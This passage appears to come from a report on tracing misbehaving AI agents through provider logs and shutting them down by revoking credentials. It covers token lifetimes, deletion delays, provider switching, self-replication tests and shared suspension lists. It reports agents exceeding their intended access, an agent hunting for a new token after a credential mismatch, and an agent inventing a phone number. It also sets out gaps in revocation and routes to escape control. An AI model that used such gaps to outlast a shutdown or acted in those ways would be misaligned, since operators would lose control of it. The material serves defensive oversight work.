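The provider has to examine only the sessions that were active when the agent read the signal, so the amount of work depends mainly on how precisely the authorised party knows when that happened. If a provider handles 5,000 new short sessions a minute, it would have to examine about 10,000 sessions for a two-minute window and 7.2 million for a whole day.

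Chocron and colleagues timed searches for exact strings across 2,000 to 13,000 sessions. The time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching the tokens that the provider already stores was about twice as fast as searching characters. A large provider would have far more sessions, but it could divide the search among many machines. Searching for meaning-based signals takes more computation because a classifier has to score every session. A victim who doesn't know which provider the agent uses has to ask several, which multiplies the work and the false matches.

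The protocol assumes that the provider keeps the content of requests for some time and links it to a session and an account. Linking requests to sessions may be difficult, since Anthropic could not reliably do so for agents on its public API. This matters less for programs such as Codex, which resend the whole conversation, because one request late in the conversation may contain all the planted features.

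The provider must also cooperate honestly and keep the search secret from the operator. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider accepts only authorised requests with a legitimate basis, limits their number and records them for audit. The protocol doesn't cover agents whose operators run the models themselves.

### What a matching record proves

A matching record shows which account was used to send a request, but not who used it. During the METR theft, the provider's records would have attributed three weeks of the thief's requests to METR. If several agents share a key, any of them could have sent the request, and a reseller's account may have thousands of users behind it. Shared payment details can link false accounts to each other, but someone still has to find out who controls them.

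The agent's purpose is harder to establish. Usage totals don't show it, and even the full text of a request can be misleading, because a security test and a real attack may contain the same instructions. A trace of the Hugging Face intrusion would have led to an evaluation. After a prompt injection, the log identifies the operator's account, not the person who caused the attack by writing the hidden instructions. The request text can help here, because those instructions should appear in it before the agent's harmful action.

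Investigators also have to consider who could have altered a record. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts examined in METR's later investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion were "spoofed". A log the agent cannot write to is better evidence than a transcript it can change, and two independent records that agree are better still.

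Logs can also support a claim that something did not happen. In May 2026 other attackers probed METR's public systems while those systems had a flaw that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. METR found no sign in its evidence that the attackers had discovered the flaw or read the data. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the logs being complete. METR has since expanded its logging of database queries and API use.

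### Privacy and zero retention

Much of this evidence exists only if somebody stores the content of requests, and that content can be very revealing. An agent that answers email sends the provider messages written by people who never agreed to use an AI service. A coding agent may send trade secrets or working keys. An intruder could steal any stored copy, so a company that turns on full logging to investigate one theft may make a later theft more damaging.

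Usage totals are less sensitive but still show when a team works and which models it uses. The provider Together AI has been testing a usage report with selected customers. Any project's key, including one created by an outside collaborator, gives access to the whole organisation's totals, and the customer can't restrict this access to administrators.

The tracing protocol doesn't show unrelated sessions to the authorised party, but the provider still has to scan the requests of everyone active in the window. A worse danger is that the protocol finds whoever read a text, whether or not they did anything wrong. A government could place a signal on an opposition website and ask providers which accounts had agents that visited it. An audit record would not prevent this if the government controlled the auditors. Providers should therefore ask for evidence of harm before each search, and the signal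 should be placed where other people's agents are unlikely to read it.

A zero-retention contract protects honest customers from leaks and from searches of their past work, but it also prevents the provider from searching past requests for signs of a particular agent. The provider may still know the account, the time and the token counts, but these can't identify one agent when many requests arrive at around the same time. The provider could scan requests as they arrive, without storing them. That would work only for signs it already knew to look for, and it would mean scanning customers who had paid for more privacy.

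How long records should be kept depends on their type. METR's thief was active for three weeks, so a company that deleted its usage totals after a week could not have reconstructed the whole theft. Totals contain no text, so keeping them for a year seems reasonable. Content needs to be kept for only a few days if the authorised party plants a signal while the agent is still active and promptly asks for a search. An agent that has stopped can't read a new signal, but investigators might still search for a distinctive passage it read earlier, such as a victim's email. That is possible only if the provider has kept requests from that time.

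Zero retention is easiest to justify for customers whose identity the provider has verified and who keep their own logs, because an investigator can ask them for the content the provider did not keep. It is poorly suited to anonymous new accounts with access to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's retention rule for its cyber programme partly follows this reasoning.

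## Stopping an agent by withdrawing its access

After using the logs to identify the account, someone still has to stop the agent. The obvious way is to revoke its model key, but an agent that has worked for a while may also hold keys to other services or have started programs that run without a model, and revoking the model key won't disable those keys or stop those programs.

### The order of a shutdown

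A full shutdown has five steps:

1. Find every credential that the agent holds or has created, including any it gave to other agents.
2. Block new ones by removing the agent's permission to create keys, open accounts or exchange its identity for tokens.
3. Revoke the existing ones.
4. Stop the machines, scheduled jobs and services that the agent started.
5. Check the logs to confirm that calls have ceased.

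An operator that suspects serious harm should revoke the model key at once and work through the list afterwards. If the operator controls the machine, it should also stop the agent program. The PocketOS agent responded to a credential mismatch by looking for another token, and revoking a key could lead an agent to do the same.

Blocking new credentials comes before revoking old ones because a program can create a replacement very quickly. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, mentions research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that a deleted AWS access key worked for another four seconds, long enough to create new credentials with it. Anthropic's system enforces part of this order. According to Anthropic's *Archive Service Account*, a customer must retire or redirect any live rule that issues tokens for a service account before retiring the account.

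The usual advice for a leaked key, as Google Cloud gives it, is to create a new credential, deploy it to every service that needs it, and only then revoke the old one, so that nothing goes down. This suits a properly working program whose key someone has copied, but if the agent itself is the problem, the procedure gives it a working replacement key.

For the fourth step, Google Cloud recommends deleting unauthorised machines immediately, or isolating them if investigators want to examine them. It also tells customers to search the logs for every call the compromised identity made, and to check whether any new keys or user accounts appeared during the incident. If any did, the operator has to repeat the steps for them.

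### What continues after the main key is gone

| What continues | Why | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A token that the agent already has | The service may check only its signature and expiry date | Blocking the account behind it, or waiting for it to expire |
| A second key | Each key is a separate credential | Revoking it, or suspending the account |
| A scheduled job | It runs at set times without a model, often with its own key | Deleting the job and revoking its key |
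| A rented computer | It runs until someone stops it, and may fetch fresh credentials from the cloud platform | Stopping it and removing its permissions |

Scheduled jobs are easy to forget because they may do nothing for days. Suppose an agent that handles invoices has written a script that emails late payers on the first of each month. The script uses a key for the email service and never calls a model. It will keep sending reminders after the company revokes the agent's model key, and its activity won't appear in the model provider's logs.

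An agent that works through a person's login can also keep some access after the login ends. At AWS, a user can keep access to certain applications for up to an hour after their sign-in portal session expires.

### An upper estimate of continued access

An operator can estimate how long an agent might keep its access with

continued access ≤ t_detect + t_decide + t_revoke + r

where the first three terms are the time to detect the problem, the time to decide what to do, and the time for the revocation to take effect. The last term, r, is the remaining life of any token that the revocation does not reach. If these are 30, 15 and 5 minutes, and the agent may hold a token with up to 60 minutes left, the total is

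30 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 110 minutes

At the rate of the February Gemini theft, that would cost about $3,100.

The token accounts for more than half of the 110 minutes. If the operator can block it as well, the estimate falls to 50 minutes, whereas making the decision instantly would save only 15 minutes. These savings matter much less when detection is slow. METR's thief had three weeks, so another hour would have made little difference.

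The formula gives an upper estimate because it assumes the agent obtained its token just before the revocation took effect. It covers only credentials the operator has found, not an overlooked key with no expiry date.

### Revocation at Google Cloud and AWS

Google Cloud's service account tokens illustrate the last term. A customer can delete the key used to obtain a token but cannot revoke the token itself. The token lasts up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has extended the limit. A 12-hour token raises the estimate above from 110 minutes to 770, or nearly 13 hours.

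However, the customer can disable or delete the service account, or apply a policy that denies it access. Google Cloud then refuses requests made with the account's tokens, including unexpired ones. The extra hour in the example therefore applies only if the customer withdraws the key and does nothing else. Google Cloud advises waiting at least 60 minutes before re-enabling a disabled account, or longer if the customer has extended token lifetimes, because an unexpired token could otherwise work again.

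AWS reaches a similar result by checking permissions at every request. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that temporary credentials stay valid until they expire, but removing their permissions makes them useless. The credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, and a policy change may take a few minutes to reach all of AWS's systems.

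AWS has a "Revoke active sessions" button for roles. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button adds a rule that denies everything to sessions started before a cut-off, which AWS sets about 30 seconds after the click to allow for delays. The rule does not affect later sessions, so an agent that still has permission to take on the role can get a new session within a minute. The rule also has no effect on long-term keys.

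Removing an agent's permissions by hand can also leave it with some access. AWS lets customers attach policies to individual resources, such as a storage folder, and these policies may still let the agent in unless the customer adds an explicit denial.

Anthropic and OpenAI issue similar short-lived tokens but are less clear about revoking them. OpenAI issues no refresh tokens, so an agent must prove its identity each time it needs a new token, and withdrawing that identity prevents the next exchange. If the customer withdraws a signing key to do this, the change can take up to ten minutes, because OpenAI caches the customer's public keys for that long. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's explains whether a token stops working early when the customer withdraws the rule under which it was issued. A careful customer would assume that the token works until it expires.

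### Google keys that worked after deletion

Even a simple API key may keep working for a while after it is deleted. Leon, writing for the security company Aikido, created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until no valid response had arrived for several minutes. In ten trials over two days, the deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google told users on the deletion screen that a deleted key could no longer make requests.

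The delay occurs because the deletion spreads gradually through Google's servers. A request succeeds if it reaches a server that has not yet received the change, so a single refusal is poor evidence that the key has stopped working everywhere. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 per cent in another.

| Google credential | Time to stop working after deletion |
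|---|---|
| Ordinary API key | About 8 to 23 minutes |
| Newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute |
| Service account key | About 5 seconds |

The faster results suggest that Google could shorten the delay for ordinary keys. A service account key stops working within seconds of revocation, but the agent may keep its access for another hour through a token it obtained with the key.

Google first declined to fix the problem Leon reported, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as an urgent bug. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect and watching the key's usage in the meantime. After deletion, though, Google's traffic graph groups rejected requests from all of a project's deleted keys under one label, so an investigator who sees continuing attempts cannot tell whether they come from the agent or from an old program that nobody has updated.

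### Switching to another provider or model

Withdrawing access to one provider stops an agent only if it can't switch to another. Much of an agent's working state is in its session log, on the operator's machine, so another model can often continue from the same conversation. The second provider couldn't read encrypted reasoning from the first, but the instructions, tool results and files would still be available. A gateway that switches models after an error may make the change automatically.

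| What the agent switches to | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|
| Another key on the same account | The customer or the provider |
| Another provider | That provider, or whoever controls the agent's network |
| Another person's key | The key's owner or its provider |
| A self-hosted model on rented computers | The cloud company |
| A self-hosted model on private machines | Whoever controls the machines |

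An agent that uses another person's key looks like a different customer, so the provider that has just suspended it may serve it again. Attackers' agents already use pools of stolen keys, as in the Artex campaign.

An agent running on a self-hosted model has no provider that can withdraw its access. In *Signals in the Noise*, a paper on detecting AI systems that operate outside human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) write that self-hosting leaves almost no traces visible from outside. They cite a study of 8,608 collections of open-weight models that people had modified to remove safety training. The modified models complied with 80 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2 per cent for the originals. An agent that switches to one of these modified models may therefore escape both the provider's bans and the model's refusals.

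An agent that switches to an open model running on affordable hardware may do worse at long tasks, and an operator can block connections to other providers in advance. Withdrawing access to the best model can therefore slow an agent down or make it fail, even when it does not stop the agent immediately.

### Tests of whether agents can obtain resources

In the examples so far, the agent already has a second key or another model. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested whether agents could obtain computing power and accounts themselves. In April 2025 it introduced RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. These include obtaining a model's weights (its trained parameters), getting money and computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. The first models tested could rent machines from cloud providers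 but had trouble with know-your-customer checks.

The AI Security Institute later reported rapid improvement on 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent. The tasks included buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves to new machines and staying there.

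These are simplified tasks in controlled environments, and the institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A real attempt would require several steps in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. But over ten independent attempts, it would have about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so it is very important to detect failed attempts.

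The summer 2025 models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. Some obstacles in the tests have also become smaller. For example, an agent can now get a temporary Cloudflare account without an identity check, although its hour of web hosting is far less than the agent would need to run a large model.

Bollinger and colleagues point to another route that avoids the hardest parts of RepliBench. An agent that keeps buying answers from model providers needs only a small machine for the agent program and continued access to at least one provider, so it does not have to steal or host a model. Such an agent would be easier to start than one with its own copy of a model, but a provider could still cut it off.

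They also describe the CRUX project, a test outside the laboratory in which researchers asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one unnecessary human intervention, and the work cost about $1,000. It invented a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, and they discovered this only when they read the logs. Because the agent was working openly on a task that people had set, the result is weak evidence that it could obtain resources against their wishes. It does suggest that requiring a phone number on a form would do little to stop an agent.

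### Why an unsupervised agent might need money

Some agents have already gone beyond the access their operators intended. An agent that escaped supervision completely would lose access to its operator's account and have to pay for its own computing or take someone else's. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million output tokens a day, which would cost around $75.

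This figure is probably too low because it leaves out the cost of input. In Zhu and colleagues' records of coding agents, output made up only 11 per cent of the cost. If the same proportion applied here, the agent would need nearly $700 a day. At either rate, an agent without new income would quickly use up a prepaid balance and stop.

The payments would be hard to recognise. Businesses already run programs that buy computing automatically at all hours, and $75 is less than the cost of eight average sessions in Zhu and colleagues' data. Some model access is available under a pseudonym, and cryptocurrency can hide the payer's identity. If an agent used several providers, each would see only part of its spending. Bollinger and colleagues write that traffic to model providers is now so common that its volume alone is not a reliable sign, and that unusual patterns stand out only in their scale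 or timing.

There may be no payments to find, because the agent could break into someone's computers or misuse the computing power its operator already provides. In the paper's second scenario, an institution legitimately deploys an agent that gradually exceeds its purpose while the institution keeps paying the bills.

The paper is based on a literature review and 14 expert interviews. Nobody has tested its methods on a real case of lost control, because none had been confirmed when it appeared in June 2026. Its most promising proposal is to monitor connections to the few providers that run the most capable models. Bollinger and colleagues rate this as only moderately feasible for outsiders and acknowledge that many of the best signals are in companies' private records. Cloud companies and model providers can see those signals but are not the organisations currently looking for this kind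 of risk, so the researchers want formal arrangements for sharing such data with independent monitors.

### The cost of stopping an agent abruptly

Cutting off an agent can itself cause damage. AWS warns that revoking a role's sessions may make users lose unsaved work, and the revocation affects everyone who uses the role, not just the agent. Disabling a Google Cloud service account immediately cuts off every program that relies on it. An agent that loses access while moving a database could leave some records in the old system and some in the new one.

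Operators often have to act before they know whether anything is wrong. Suppose there is a probability p that an attacker controls the agent, and that an investigation lasting t hours would settle the question. Waiting is cheaper if

p × h × t < (1 − p) × D

where h is the hourly loss if the suspicion is right, and D is the cost of interrupting a healthy agent. With p at 20 per cent, a 30-minute investigation and D at $500, the right side is $400. At the $1,715 an hour of the February Gemini theft, the left side is about $170, so the operator should investigate first. At the $120,000 an hour that Mandiant saw in one case, it is $12,000, and the operator should cut the agent off at once. The formula works less well for harm that no payment can reverse, such as publishing private records, where even a small probability may justify an immediate stop.

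Reversible measures make it less risky to act quickly. A Google Cloud deny policy blocks a service account without destroying it, so the operator can restore access if the alarm was false. AWS lets customers block a single session, based on the identity behind it, without interrupting other sessions that share the role. This works only if the customer recorded that identity when the session began, which is another reason to give each agent its own identity.

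AWS's *Revoke user access* recommends automating the steps for revoking access in advance, and Google Cloud suggests testing any script for mass revocation on a few users first. A company could run a similar test on its agents by revoking one agent's access at a quiet time and checking what still runs the next day. For agents that change important data, it should also write down how a person can finish or undo an interrupted job. Asking the agent to clean up before it loses access is reasonable after an ordinary fault, but not if someone else may be controlling it.

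### A common list of suspended customers

An agent's operator can respond to a suspension by signing up with another provider, which may not know about the suspension. Anthropic shares signs of account-fraud campaigns with other companies, but it is unclear how often providers tell each other about individual suspensions.

The main argument for a common list is speed. Without one, each provider has to discover the same misuse separately, and the operator gains a new period of access each time. A list would also make false accounts more expensive, raising f in the earlier formula for replacing banned accounts, because a network could no longer reuse an identity or payment card that another provider had rejected.

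But a list would spread mistakes as quickly as correct decisions. In the earlier fraud-detection example, a provider wrongly suspended 9,760 honest customers. If four other providers copied its list without checking, each of those customers could lose access to five providers instead of one. Victims of key theft might also end up on the list. If METR's provider had suspended the account during the theft and reported it, other providers might have refused an organisation that tests their models for safety.

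A shared list also raises a commercial objection, because it would let the few companies that supply the best models decide together who may build on any of them. A provider might add a customer to the list over a contract dispute, or use other providers' entries to identify their customers.

A list would also catch fewer agents than it might seem to, because it would identify accounts, people or payment cards, and an agent doesn't need to keep using any of them. An agent that switched to a stolen key or a self-hosted model would avoid the list.

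Providers should share evidence about serious cases rather than a general list of rejected customers. A useful report would describe the misuse, give the payment details or network addresses involved, and state how certain the provider is. The recipient would check its own accounts before acting. An independent body could hold the reports so that competitors don't see one another's customers. Each report should expire after a fixed period. If a customer wins an appeal, the provider that filed the report should have to withdraw it everywhere.
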